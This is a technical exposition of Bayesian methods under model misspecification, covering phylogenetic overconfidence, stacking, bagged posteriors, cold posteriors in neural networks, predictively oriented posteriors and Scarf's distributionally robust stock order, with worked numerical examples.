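The convenient formula therefore comes from a distance that has this weakness, and other distances take more work. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) describes maximizing the coarsened likelihood directly as quite challenging in general. For total variation, it gives a method that reweights the observations and approximately finds the maximum in large samples. This method produces a point estimate but not a posterior.

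Owhadi and colleagues suggest that coarse models may be safer than highly detailed ones when information is limited. Rounding the data sometimes helps because Bayesian inference is robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes. But in their worst-case analysis, collecting more data at a fixed resolution doesn't prevent brittleness.

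## Choosing among wrong evolutionary trees: model averaging, stacking and bagging

Biologists compare the DNA of living species to work out how they are related, and draw the result as a tree that branches wherever one lineage became two. Since the 1990s, many have used Bayesian methods, which give each possible tree a posterior probability. These probabilities are often suspiciously high. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave one tree a probability of 0.9999 from 739 DNA sites. The same data can give near-certain support to conflicting trees if the analyst changes the model of how DNA evolves or uses protein sequences instead of the DNA that encodes them.

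Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, trace this overconfidence to comparing models that are all about equally wrong. (*PNAS* published the paper as *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*.) With the blood samples, more data led to ever more clusters. Here the list of trees is fixed, and more data make the learner more certain of one of them, even when no tree warrants that certainty.

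### Three trees and no evidence for any of them

In the main simulation, the true tree for four species is a star, in which all four branches meet at one point. The candidate models include only the three binary trees, which pair species A with B, C or D and connect that pair to the other two species by an internal branch. By symmetry, the data contain no evidence for one binary tree over another, so most biologists would want each to have a probability of about a third.

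The learner's model of evolution is also wrong because it assumes that every site changes at the same rate, while some sites in the simulated DNA change faster than others. Fast sites produce more coincidental matches between species than the model predicts, and an internal branch can presumably account for some of them. The best-fitting internal branch is therefore slightly longer than zero in all three trees, and the trees make different predictions although they are equally wrong.

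In a second simulation, one of the binary trees is true, with a very short internal branch. The model of evolution is still wrong, but it is less wrong with this tree than with the other two. The table shows how often the learner gave a tree more than 99% probability in 1,000 simulated data sets of each size.

| DNA sites | Star tree true: any binary tree above 99% | Binary tree true: a wrong tree above 99% |
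|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 77% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% | 0% |
| 10,000,000 | 97% | 0% |

When the star tree is true, adding data leads the learner to assign near certainty to an arbitrary tree, and that tree varies between data sets. When a binary tree is true, the learner finds it with enough data, but with 10,000 sites it still assigns near certainty to a wrong tree in one data set out of six.

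Another explanation for the high probabilities is that neighbouring sites influence each other, so the data contain less information than the model assumes. Yang and Zhu reply that DNA that doesn't code for proteins should then give less extreme probabilities, because its sites are probably more independent, but in practice it gives more extreme ones. Their simulations also produce extreme probabilities when sites are independent, so dependence isn't necessary.

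### A random walk between 0.4 and 0.6

Yang and Zhu's simplest example of the same problem is a fair coin with two candidate probabilities of heads, 0.4 and 0.6. Each toss moves the log-odds between the candidates up or down by 0.405, so the log-odds follow a random walk. A candidate gets more than 99% of the posterior probability when the log-odds in its favour are above 4.6, which takes at least 12 more heads than tails, or the reverse, however long the sequence. The typical difference between heads and tails grows with the number of tosses, so such certainty becomes more common. One candidate has more than 99% in 27% of samples after 100 tosses, in 73% after 1,000 and in 99% after a million (own calculation). A safety bound that depends on the posterior can swing in the same way.

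An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but a near-tie behaves similarly up to large sample sizes. If the candidates are 0.42 and 0.6, the learner eventually favors 0.42, which is closer to the truth. After 1,000 tosses, though, it still gives 0.6 more than 99% probability in 14.8% of samples. Yang and Zhu find that this error occurs in more than 1% of samples at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. The error requires candidates on opposite sides of the truth. With 0.4 and 0.42, both too low, the learner reliably prefers 0.42.

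The "good, bad and ugly" of their title are three ways the posterior probability of a model can behave when the models compared are equally good. In the good outcome, the probability is stable and moderate, which happens when the models are identical or overlap at their best-fitting values. In the bad outcome, it varies randomly between 0 and 1 from one data set to another, because the models only approach the same predictions as data accumulate. This may do little harm, since an analyst who looks at the fitted models will see that they agree. In the ugly outcome, the probability ends up near 0 or near 1, because equally wrong models make different predictions, as in the coin example and the star-tree simulation. Yang and Zhu think this case is the most relevant to real data.

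### Putting the star tree on the list

An obvious remedy is to give the star tree some prior probability. Lewis (2026) teaches this in his phylogenetics course with the coin analogy. He points out that the usual prior isn't really flat, because it leaves out every tree in which more than two branches split at one point. *Dissolving the star tree paradox* defends the same solution on philosophical grounds. It argues that this is better than a prior that makes internal branches shorter as the data set grows, because such a prior would make beliefs held before seeing the data depend on how much data there will be.

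The remedy works well in the coin example. With 520 heads in 1,000 tosses, a third candidate of 0.5 would beat 0.6 by about 220,000 to 1 (own calculation). For trees, however, Yang and Zhu object that a simultaneous split into several species may be biologically implausible, and that the results are extremely sensitive to the prior.

Adding the true tree to the list doesn't add the true distribution if every tree comes with the same wrong model of evolution. In the four-species simulation, the star tree is the true one, but each of the three binary trees fits best with an internal branch longer than zero and so is closer to the data than the star tree is. With enough data, the learner would therefore reject the star tree and go back to choosing among the binary trees.

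### Bayesian model averaging

A forecaster doesn't have to choose a single model. Bayesian model averaging combines the forecasts of models M₁ to M_K using their posterior probabilities:

p(new | data) = Σₖ P(Mₖ | data) × p(new | Mₖ, data),

where P(Mₖ | data) is proportional to the model's prior probability times its marginal likelihood. The coin learner's predictive distribution is the simplest case, because each of its models contains only one candidate.

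If one model on the list is true and the priors are right, this average is the probability of the new observation given the data. Since log-loss is proper, no other forecast then has a lower expected log-loss. The weights express uncertainty about which model is true, so they should concentrate on one model as this uncertainty disappears. When all the models are false, the weights still concentrate on the closest one, and the forecaster loses the benefit of averaging, even if a mixture of the models would forecast much better.

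Even when the true model is on the list, the priors on the models' parameters can mislead Bayesian model averaging. Suppose a parameter is probably between −1 and 1, and its prior is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Yao and colleagues point out that raising the standard deviation to 100 barely affects the model's forecasts but makes its posterior probability about ten times smaller. In one of their simulations, the largest regression on the list was true, and most methods found it in large samples, but its priors kept Bayesian model averaging from doing so.

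### Conclusive evidence for five different models

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar instability in published research. One example is Smets and Wouters's well-known model of the American economy, which central banks use as a starting point for their own models. Smets and Wouters compared it with eight variants, one of which got a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times in blocks, to preserve the order of events within each block, and recalculated the probabilities. In 35% of the resampled data sets, one model got a probability above 0.99, but five different models did so across those data sets. Smets and Wouters continued with their original version, which had a probability of 0.01.

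The other case used brain scans of 25 people to find out where speech enters a network of three brain regions. The published analysis gave one region a probability of 1.00, but some resampled data sets gave conclusive evidence for another.

To find out when this happens, Oelrich and colleagues calculated how much the log of the Bayes factor, the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, varies between samples. For two linear regressions that assume the same noise variance,

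variance = r × D + r² × U / 2.

Here r is the true noise variance divided by the assumed one. D measures how far apart the two models' best approximations are, and U measures how much flexibility each model has that the other lacks. Overconfidence is therefore more likely when the models differ widely, are flexible in different ways, or underestimate the noise. The laboratory that assumed a variance of 1 instead of 4 would have r = 4, which makes the first term 4 times as large and the second 16 times as large (own calculation).

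The formula doesn't directly include how wrong the models are, though very wrong models can differ more from each other. It also gives a reason to doubt the common advice to represent uncertainty with a few very different models. Oelrich and colleagues accept this advice if the analyst can fill the space between those models with intermediate ones, but with only a few models the posterior will probably be overconfident.

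### Stacking: scoring the mixture

Stacking chooses the weights for their effect on the combined forecast. The idea began with averages of point predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole predictive distributions. For each observation yᵢ, they fit every model to the other observations and record the probability it gives to yᵢ. They then choose weights wₖ, which can't be negative and must sum to one, to maximize

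(1/n) Σᵢ log [ Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | other observations, Mₖ) ].

Stacking averages over models inside the logarithm, so one model's error can cancel another's. It rewards such mixtures because its purpose is to forecast well, whereas SafeBayes is designed to avoid rewarding them because it is used to find a single good candidate.

For the coin, the mixture's probability of heads is 0.4 times one weight plus 0.6 times the other, and its score is highest when this probability equals the observed share of heads. If half the tosses are heads, each candidate gets a weight of one half and the forecast matches a fair coin. For the earlier pair of 0.3 and 0.6, the weights would be one third and two thirds, which ordinary Bayes reached after ten tosses and then moved away from. In the star-tree simulation, the three trees are interchangeable, so stacking should give each a weight of about one third in large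 samples (own calculation).

Refitting every model once for each observation would take too long, so Yao and colleagues fit each model once and estimate the fit without yᵢ by giving more weight to parameter values under which yᵢ is improbable. A few of these importance weights can become huge, so they smooth the largest 20% with a fitted curve. If the curve shows that the estimate is unreliable, they refit the model without yᵢ.

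Yao and colleagues first compared the methods on eight candidates, all normal distributions with variance 1 and with means from 1 to 8. The true mean is 3.4. Bayesian model averaging settles on the candidate with mean 3, whose divergence from the truth is 0.08 nats. Stacking mixes mainly the candidates with means 3 and 4, which reduces the divergence to about 0.01 nats. The mixture is wider than the true distribution, so here it overestimates the chance of a reading above 7 by a factor of more than three, while the single candidate underestimates it by a factor of five (own calculation). When they added extra copies of the candidate with mean 4, the weights in Bayesian model averaging shifted and its forecasts got worse, but stacking was unaffected.

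They then simulated an outcome that depended on 15 inputs, with 15 candidate regressions that each used only one input. Stacking forecast new data better than model averaging or choosing a single model at nearly all sample sizes from 5 to 200. In another simulation, with at most 50 observations, stacking also did better than fitting a full mixture model, which took about 30 times as long. These simulations suit stacking because the test data come from the same process as the training data. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) also cites earlier work in which stacking was more robust than model averaging, possibly because it uses cross-validation.

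### What the stacking weights can't do

The weights aren't probabilities that the models are true. With 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the models that give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6 are both clearly false, but each gets a weight of one half. Treating these weights as beliefs gives wrong answers about longer sequences. If the coin had an even chance of following either model, the probability of ten tails in a row would be 0.31%, about three times too high. Applying the mixture separately to each toss gives the correct 0.098% (own calculation).

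Yao and colleagues modelled whether 3,020 households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells switched to a safer one. Stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible model and 0.09 to a simple model that is a special case of it. These weights would be odd as degrees of belief, since the simple model can't be true unless the flexible one is too. They are reasonable for forecasting because the simple model partly corrects an error in the flexible one, which wrongly predicts that, among households very near a safe well, those farther from it switch less often.

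Stacking also needs enough data of the kind it will forecast. Yao and colleagues found their held-out scores unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter. Rare harms require much more data. In the accident example, the true rate was 1 in 10,000, and the two candidates were ten times too low and ten times too high. With one accident in 10,000 trials, stacking gives the low-rate candidate a weight of 10/11 and recovers the true rate exactly, while ordinary Bayes gives a rate nearly seven times too low. But there is a 37% chance of no accidents in 10,000 trials, in which case stacking gives all the weight to the low-rate candidate and its forecast is ten times too low (own calculation).

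An error that all the models share remains in the mixture. If the candidates for the fair coin were 0.6 and 0.7, stacking would choose 0.6. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge, and Yoo (2018) repeats in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, that a weighted sum of forecasts can't reproduce a distribution that arises in some other way, such as by adding up several random quantities. In the simulation with 15 inputs, the true outcome is a sum of 15 effects, so no mixture of one-input regressions reproduces it. Yao and colleagues would ideally build one larger model that includes the separate ones as special cases, and they recommend stacking when this is too difficult.

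### Bagged posteriors

Biologists usually want to know which tree is right, and good predictions of DNA sites don't answer that question. Bagging addresses it and makes the answer depend less on the particular sample. The analyst computes the ordinary posterior for each of many bootstrap resamples of the data, then averages these posteriors. Two groups of biologists suggested the method for evolutionary trees in 2002 and 2003. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, worked out the theory for choosing between models. They found that about 100 resampled data sets were enough when each was as large as the original, and a computer can process them in parallel.

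For two equally wrong models, they prove that each model's ordinary posterior probability ends up near 0 or near 1, with equal chance. The bagged probability is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the resampled data sets are as large as the original. It approaches one half if the size of the resampled data sets becomes a vanishing fraction of the original size but still grows faster than the square root of the original size. The table shows the results for 520 heads in 1,000 tosses. A fair coin gives a lead at least this large, for either heads or tails, in about one sample in five (own calculation).

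| Method | Weight on 0.6 | Forecast probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.9999999 | 0.600 |
| Bagging, 1,000 tosses per resample | 0.90 | 0.579 |
| Bagging, 178 tosses per resample | 0.69 | 0.539 |
| Stacking | 0.60 | 0.520 |

When each resample is as large as the original dataset, the bagged posterior gives one candidate more than 99% probability in about 2% of samples, while the ordinary posterior does so in 73% (own calculation).

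Bagging also helps when one model is somewhat better. If the expected evidence for the better model is twice the standard deviation of the evidence between samples, the ordinary posterior in large samples puts nearly all its probability on the worse model in about 1 experiment in 50. Huggins and Miller state that the bagged posterior gives the worse model more than 90% probability in only 7 experiments in 100,000, but their formula gives about 1 in 2,000 (own calculation), which is still a large improvement.

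They tested the method on simulated regressions, in which only one or two of many correlated inputs mattered, and on real data, including evolutionary trees. When the models were misspecified, the bagged results were more consistent from one data set to another and favoured the best models more reliably. The drawback was that when one of the models was correct, the bagged probabilities were slightly less extreme than the ordinary ones.

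Smaller resamples give more stable probabilities but discard more information. For n observations, Huggins and Miller recommend resamples of size n^0.95 by default, or about 700 out of 1,000. If the models are probably badly wrong and there are enough data, they suggest n^0.75, which gives the 178 in the table. To decide between the two, they compare the variances of the ordinary and bagged posteriors for a parameter. With full-size resamples, the bagged variance should be about twice the ordinary one if the model is correct. For the laboratory with the wrong spread, it would be five times the ordinary one, because the resampled averages vary more than the model predicts (own calculation). Their index of mismatch would then be 0.6, above their suggested cutoff of 0.3.

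Bagging makes the choice of model more reproducible, but the chosen model can still be wrong. If the candidate heads probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6 and 1,000 tosses give 500 heads, full-size bagging puts more than 99.9% of the weight on 0.6, and its forecast is as far from the truth as that of ordinary Bayes (own calculation).

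## Neural network classifiers and what tempering does to prediction

SafeBayes and coarsening both correct for misspecification by making a model learn more slowly from its data. In a 2020 experiment, however, neural networks predicted better when they learned much faster than Bayes' rule allows.

A neural network classifier uses thousands or millions of numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a photograph, into a probability for each possible label. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the log-loss on small batches of examples and ends with a single setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network has a prior over the weights and averages the predictions of many settings drawn from the posterior.

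### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, raised the whole posterior, both the likelihood and the prior, to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. Ordinary Bayes has T = 1, and a posterior with T below 1 is called cold. At T = 0.1 the likelihood has a learning rate of η = 10, as if the learner had seen every example ten times.

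They tried this on two tasks. They trained one network to sort small photographs into ten classes, using 50,000 examples from the CIFAR-10 data set, and another to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, using 20,000 reviews. After long sampling runs, they averaged the forecasts from 27 settings of the weights for images and 7 for text.

At T = 1 the averaged forecasts were worse than those of a single network trained by SGD, which was 92.2% accurate on the images. Accuracy and log-loss on the images improved markedly once T was below 0.1. The forecasts were still better than the single network's at T = 0.0001, where 50,000 photographs count as much as 500 million (own calculation). The text network did best with T between about 0.01 and 0.2. Other researchers had already used cold posteriors, in one case because of a bug.

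Wenzel and colleagues spent much of the paper looking for a fault in their sampling. When they simulated data from small networks for which T = 1 had to be optimal, their sampler did best at T = 1. Changing the batch size didn't remove the advantage of lower temperatures, and they extrapolated that even an infinite number of samples wouldn't remove it. The prior and the likelihood therefore seemed the most likely causes.

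### Labels, augmentation, priors and underfitting

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributed the cold posterior effect to the way people curate such data sets. Suppose a photograph enters the collection only if three labellers agree on it, and each independently calls it a cat with probability p. All three call it a cat with probability p³, so the correct likelihood is the usual one cubed, which corresponds to a learning rate of η = 3. To justify η = 10, ten labellers would have to agree (own calculation). *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation can explain only part of the effect.

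Data augmentation has more evidence behind it. Programmers often flip and crop the training photographs at random, so the network trains on many versions of each, but the likelihood still counts each photograph once. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that the cold posterior effect disappeared when the 2020 code was rerun without augmentation. The same paper reports a sampling run that used much more computation, equivalent to over 60 million training passes through the photographs. At T = 1, its forecasts beat those of SGD and an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks in both accuracy and log-loss.

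Augmentation can't explain why cooling helped on the film reviews in 2020, because the text network didn't use any. But in the 2021 experiments, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-loss for text as well, among temperatures from 0.03 to 10. One difference is the prior on the weights, which had a variance of 1 in 2020 and about 1/40 in 2021. Cooling the whole posterior to temperature T also shrinks the variance of a normal prior from 1 to T. The best temperatures for text in 2020 therefore correspond to prior variances between 0.01 and 0.2, a range that includes 1/40 (own calculation). Cooling may have helped the text network more by narrowing the prior than by giving the data extra weight.

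Wenzel and colleagues also had evidence against the prior, since image networks drawn from it tended to assign nearly all photographs to the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the cold posterior effect, at least with data augmentation. Evidence on better priors is also mixed. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, priors that depend on the data seem to weaken the effect in smaller networks and strengthen it in larger ones.

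Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, finds a condition that several of these explanations may share. Misspecification produces a cold posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data less well than it could. Suppose a prior carries the weight of 20 imaginary photographs of some kind, half of them cats, and ten real photographs of that kind are all cats. Ordinary Bayes gives the next one a 67% chance of being a cat, and a learning rate of 10 on the likelihood raises this to 92% (own calculation). If nearly all such photographs are cats, the second prediction is more accurate. In the SafeBayes regression, the posterior had the opposite fault because it relied too heavily on the extra inputs. The two findings are therefore compatible, and neither raising nor lowering the learning rate is correct for misspecified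 models in general.

The dispute has narrowed but hasn't ended. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, attribute much of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and treat the idea of a flawed posterior as a misconception. They advocate sampling methods, so one would expect this reading from them. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites work in which the effect survived without augmentation in some network designs. It also reports that Marek and co-authors (*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, 2024) attribute the effect to misspecification that makes the network underfit or treat the labels as noisier than they are. Cold posteriors also do better outside classification. In *Priors Matter* (2025), programs that learned to play simple video games scored higher at lower temperatures, over 50 runs at each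 of five temperatures.

Some cold posteriors compensate for approximations in the computation. Many researchers replace the exact posterior with a simpler distribution that treats the weights as independent. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) proves that in simple, sufficiently wide linear networks, the predictions from such an approximation revert to those of the prior, as if there were no data. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) gives cases in which cooling the approximation recovers the predictions of the exact, uncooled posterior. The evidence suggests that the benefit of cooling has several causes whose importance varies with the network, and a good score at a low temperature doesn't identify which one is responsible.

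The 2021 paper also shows that carefully sampled networks at T = 1 can be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. When the test photographs were blurred or otherwise corrupted, these networks did worse than ensembles, and under heavy corruption they did worse than a single SGD network. Lowering the temperature helped considerably.

### When the learning rate stops mattering

In many other models, the choice of η hardly affects predictions. McLatchie and colleagues, whose study of tempering left out coarsened posteriors, prove that as data accumulate, all values of η between two fixed positive bounds give nearly the same predictions, whether or not the model is true.

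The proof needs two assumptions. First, candidates near the closest candidate must make similar forecasts, in the sense that the squared Hellinger distance between two such forecasts is at most a constant M times the squared distance between the parameters. Second, the power posterior must put almost all its mass within a shrinking radius ε of the closest candidate, and the best-fitting candidate must approach the closest one with an error of about ν.

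Almost all the candidates with posterior weight then make the same forecast, so their average hardly depends on how the weight is spread among them. With high probability, the total variation distance between the power posterior's forecast and the best-fitting candidate's forecast is at most

2 × max( ε + exp(−Cnηε²/M), ν ),

where C is a constant. Every term goes to zero. The same conclusion holds for KL divergence and for generalized Bayes with other losses, provided that the posterior concentrates.

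McLatchie and colleagues illustrate this with measurements from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They generated 1,000 data sets of each size n, fitted a normal model with the correct variance, and tried learning rates η from 0.01 to 100. Over most of that range, the forecasts were almost equally far from the truth. This is because the forecast variance with a flat prior is 1 + 1/(ηn) (own calculation), which is close to 1 unless ηn is small.

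| Measurements | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 1 | η = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.001 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.01 | 1.0001 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 1.001 | 1.0001 | 1.000001 |

This makes it hard to choose η by testing forecasts on held-out data. When McLatchie and colleagues tried cross-validation in small samples, it mostly selected either η = 0, which ignores the data, or η = ∞, which uses only the best-fitting candidate.

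An infinite learning rate η isn't a safe default, however. If a coin has a 60% chance of heads, three tosses all come up tails 6.4% of the time (own calculation). The best-fitting candidate then gives heads zero probability, and any finite learning rate would have done better. In their simulations of such data, η still mattered in some samples of 100 observations.

The exception lasts longer for rare dangers, because the theorem bounds the absolute difference between two probabilities, not their ratio. Suppose the true accident rate is 1 in 10,000, the prior on the rate is uniform, and 1,000 trials produce no accidents. The forecast probability of an accident is then about 1 in 100 with η = 0.1, 1 in 1,000 with η = 1, and 1 in 10,000 with η = 10. The highest and lowest forecasts differ by less than one percentage point but by a factor of 100, which matters for a safety check. After a million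 trials with 100 accidents, the three forecasts agree to within about 10% (own calculation).

The theorem doesn't contradict SafeBayes, whose gains came while the ordinary posterior was still spread over bad candidates.

McLatchie and colleagues say that their assumptions never hold for neural networks. Many settings of the weights give identical predictions, for instance when two hidden units swap places, so there is no single closest candidate for the posterior to concentrate around. They still suggest that the cold posterior effect is a case of their more general result. This seems to fit only part of the evidence. Because the theorem is about equal forecasts, it could explain why temperatures far below 0.1 all do about equally well, but it can't explain why T = 1 did clearly worse.

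### Tempering the forecast as well

Changing η can't correct a forecast that it hardly affects. This is why lowering η corrected the laboratory's interval for the mean but not its forecasts, which still assumed a variance of 1 instead of 4.

Wu and Martin proposed in 2021 to temper twice. After computing the power posterior, the user also raises each candidate's forecast density to the power η before averaging:

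forecast(x) ∝ averageθ [ p(x; θ)^η ],

where the average is over the power posterior and the result is rescaled so that the total probability is one.

In the laboratory example, p(x; θ) is proportional to exp(−(x − θ)²/2). Raising it to the power 1/4 gives exp(−(x − θ)²/8), a normal density with variance 4. With 100 measurements, averaging over the uncertain mean adds 0.04, so the forecast variance is 4.04. If the sample average is zero, the forecast chance of a value above 4 is 2.3%, which matches the true figure. For a value above 8, the forecast chance is about 1 in 29,000 and the true chance is 1 in 32,000 (own calculation).

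A single power corrects both the interval and the forecast because the laboratory's model has the right shape and is wrong only in scale. In the SafeBayes regression, η = 1/2 would double the noise variance everywhere. That is correct at the noisy points, but it widens the forecast at the noiseless points, where it was already too wide (own calculation).

Tempering a forecast can overshoot badly when events are rare. If a model puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 100,000 and the true chance is 1 in 10,000, tempering with η = 1/4 raises the forecast to 5.3%, over 500 times too high. An η of 0.8 would have given the true chance (own calculation). The error is at least on the safe side, since any η below 1 raises a small probability. A learning rate above 1, as in cold posteriors, would push the forecast below the model's original 1 in 100,000.

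### Scoring the averaged forecast

Wenzel and colleagues suggested in 2020 that, when the model is wrong, posteriors that encourage the candidates to differ from one another might be a better target than the Bayes posterior. This more radical option came from work by Masegosa, which they had learned of too late to test. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) develop the idea into a general method in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*.

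They start from the optimization problem whose solution is Bayes' rule, and replace the average of the candidates' separate losses with the loss of the averaged forecast. A predictively oriented posterior is the set of weights q that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ −log averageθ [ p(xᵢ; θ) ] + KL(q ‖ prior)/λ,

where the average is over q and λ sets the weight of the data against the prior. With λ = n, the data have the same weight as in ordinary Bayes. Any other proper score can replace the log-loss.

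Like stacking, the new objective averages the candidates' predictions before taking logarithms, but its weights cover a continuum of candidates and are restrained by a prior. For the fair coin with candidates 0.3 and 0.6, ordinary Bayes put nearly all its weight on 0.6 after 50 heads in 100 tosses. The new objective, with λ = 100, gives 0.6 a weight of about 0.65 and forecasts heads with probability 0.495. With more tosses, the weight approaches two thirds and the forecast approaches one half (own calculation).

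McLatchie and colleagues prove that the forecasts converge to those of the best possible mixture of candidates. If the model is correct, this posterior concentrates on the truth, as an ordinary posterior does. If mixing several candidates would improve the forecast, it keeps weight on all of them, however much data there are. Their motivating example is cosmology, where the standard model's prediction of the universe's expansion rate conflicts with direct measurements. More of the same data shouldn't make anyone more certain of a parameter setting that can't explain those data.

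In the laboratory example, the best mixture spreads the candidate means around the true mean with a variance of 3. Adding the model's own variance of 1 gives 4, so the forecast is exactly right. If the true variance were 1/4, the posterior would concentrate on a single candidate and the forecast would remain too wide, because averaging normal distributions of variance 1 never produces a narrower one (own calculation). Mixing can therefore correct a forecast that is too narrow but not one that is too wide, which is the better way round when the danger is in the tail.

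However, the posterior's spread no longer measures uncertainty about the parameter. The laboratory's 95% interval for the mean should extend about 0.4 to either side, but an interval taken from the ideal predictively oriented posterior would extend 3.4, and more measurements wouldn't shrink it (own calculation). McLatchie and colleagues call this irreducible uncertainty due to misspecification, which is fair for the forecast but misleading for someone who only wants the mean. A system that learns continuously would also have to keep its earlier data to use the new method, as it would with coarsening.

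### Sampling with a team of candidates

Computing the new posterior was difficult at first. The weight of each candidate depends on what all the others predict, so there is no formula for its density, and standard sampling programs need one. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, get around this by sampling teams of m candidates at a time. Each team has a density that a computer can evaluate:

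density(team) ∝ exp( −mλ × score of the team's averaged forecast ) × the prior of each member,

where a lower score is better. Standard programs can therefore draw teams from it, and pooling the members of all the teams gives an approximation to the posterior.

The approximation improves as the teams get larger. Under conditions on the score and the best mixture, the forecast's expected error is at most that of the best mixture, plus a sampling term of roughly log(n)/√n and a term of order 1/m. The user can shrink the last term by choosing a larger m, which takes more computing time.

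With the log-loss, a faster method is sometimes available. For each observation, the program draws members of the ensemble at random a fixed number of times, favouring those that gave the observation a high probability. It then updates each member using the observations for which that member was drawn, and repeats the cycle.

The applications are small but varied. In a simulated epidemic, the infection rate fell from 0.25 to 0.20 partway through, as it might after a lockdown, while the model assumed a constant rate. The ordinary Bayesian posterior concentrated tightly around a single value between the two. The predictively oriented posterior, with teams of 16, had two peaks, one for each period. When the model was correct, the methods agreed.

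They also analysed crime counts from 85 regions of France in the 1830s. Teams of 16 already predicted left-out regions significantly better than ordinary Bayes did, and the voting method took about the same computing time as ordinary Bayes. With teams of 256, the voting method took about two minutes to produce 4,000 draws, while a standard sampler took four hours.

In the physics example, physicists fired neutrons at calcium and measured how many scattered at each angle. They use a simplified model of the process because the exact calculation involves 41 interacting particles. Ordinary Bayes produced 68% intervals that contained only half of the observations. A robust loss, which limits the influence of outliers, was similarly overconfident because the model's errors were systematic. The predictively oriented forecast had a more realistic spread, and its estimates of the sharpness of the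 nucleus's edge agreed better with published values.

These results are promising, but the theory doesn't yet cover regressions with inputs or observations that depend on one another, and the French data have both. Larger teams are also harder to sample from. None of the three applications uses a neural network.

For rare harms, the method has the same weakness as stacking, because it can learn only from the data. With the two accident candidates from the stacking example, equal prior weights and λ = n, one accident in 10,000 trials gives a forecast of 1.26 in 10,000, close to the true rate of 1 in 10,000. With no accidents, the forecast is again ten times too low (own calculation).

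## Ordering stock when demand is uncertain: distributionally robust optimization

The repairs so far change what a learner believes or forecasts. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) keeps the forecast and makes the decision more cautious. It considers a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set, and picks the decision whose worst expected loss over that set is smallest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) credits the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when demand is uncertain.

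### Scarf's order

Suppose a shop buys units for 1 each, sells them for 4, and throws away whatever it doesn't sell. It has to order before it knows the demand D. It knows that D has mean 100 and standard deviation 20, but not the shape of its distribution.

Sales equal demand minus unmet demand, so for any order q the worst distribution is the one with the highest average unmet demand. Unmet demand is half the sum of |D − q| and D − q. The average of D − q is fixed by the mean, and the average of |D − q| can't exceed the square root of the average of (D − q)². With mean μ and standard deviation σ, this gives

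average unmet demand ≤ ½ [ √(σ² + (q − μ)²) − (q − μ) ].

A distribution with only two possible values, equally far above and below q, reaches this limit. With the limit in the profit formula, the order with the highest worst-case profit is

q = μ + (σ/2) × [ √((p − c)/c) − √(c/(p − c)) ],

where p is the price and c the cost. For the shop this is 111.5 units. The worst distribution for that order gives a demand of 88.5 with probability 75% and 134.6 with probability 25%, and the expected profit is then 265.4. If the standard deviation were above 173, no order would have a positive worst-case profit, and the shop should order nothing (own calculation).

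A shop that assumed normal demand would order 113.5 units. If demand really is normal, that order earns 274.6 on average and Scarf's order earns 274.5, so using Scarf's rule costs the shop almost nothing. The shop also gains little from it, because the normal order's worst-case profit is only 0.1 lower than that of Scarf's order. The cautious order can also be the larger one. At a price of 20, lost sales are so expensive that Scarf's rule gives an order of 141.3 units, compared with 132.9 under the normal model (own calculation).

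### Three kinds of ambiguity set

In general, DRO solves

minimize over decisions x: the maximum, over P in the ambiguity set, of the average under P of loss(x, Z),

where Z is the uncertain quantity. Kuhn and colleagues place this between two older methods. Stochastic programming assumes that the distribution of Z is known. If it is only an estimate, the decision that looks best tends to disappoint, because optimization favours decisions that benefit from the errors in the estimate. Robust optimization ignores probabilities and prepares for the worst single outcome. If the shop's demand could be anything from 0 to 200, this method would tell it to order nothing.

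Scarf used a moment set, which contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. Such sets require little information, but they include distributions of very different shapes, some of them implausible. They also don't shrink to the true distribution as data accumulate, since even knowing the mean and variance exactly doesn't determine the shape. Delage and Ye (2010) allow for uncertainty about the moments and show how to choose a set that contains the true distribution with any desired confidence.

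A divergence ball contains the distributions within some radius r of a reference distribution, which may be a fitted model or the observed sample. For a KL ball around a reference P̂, the condition is KL(P ‖ P̂) ≤ r. This ball contains infinitely many distributions, but the worst expected loss over it has a simple dual formula:

worst expected loss = minimum over λ > 0 of { λr + λ log average_P̂[ exp(loss/λ) ] }.

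The formula follows from a result by Donsker and Varadhan, which says that for any bounded function f,

average_P[f] ≤ KL(P ‖ P̂) + log average_P̂[ exp(f) ].

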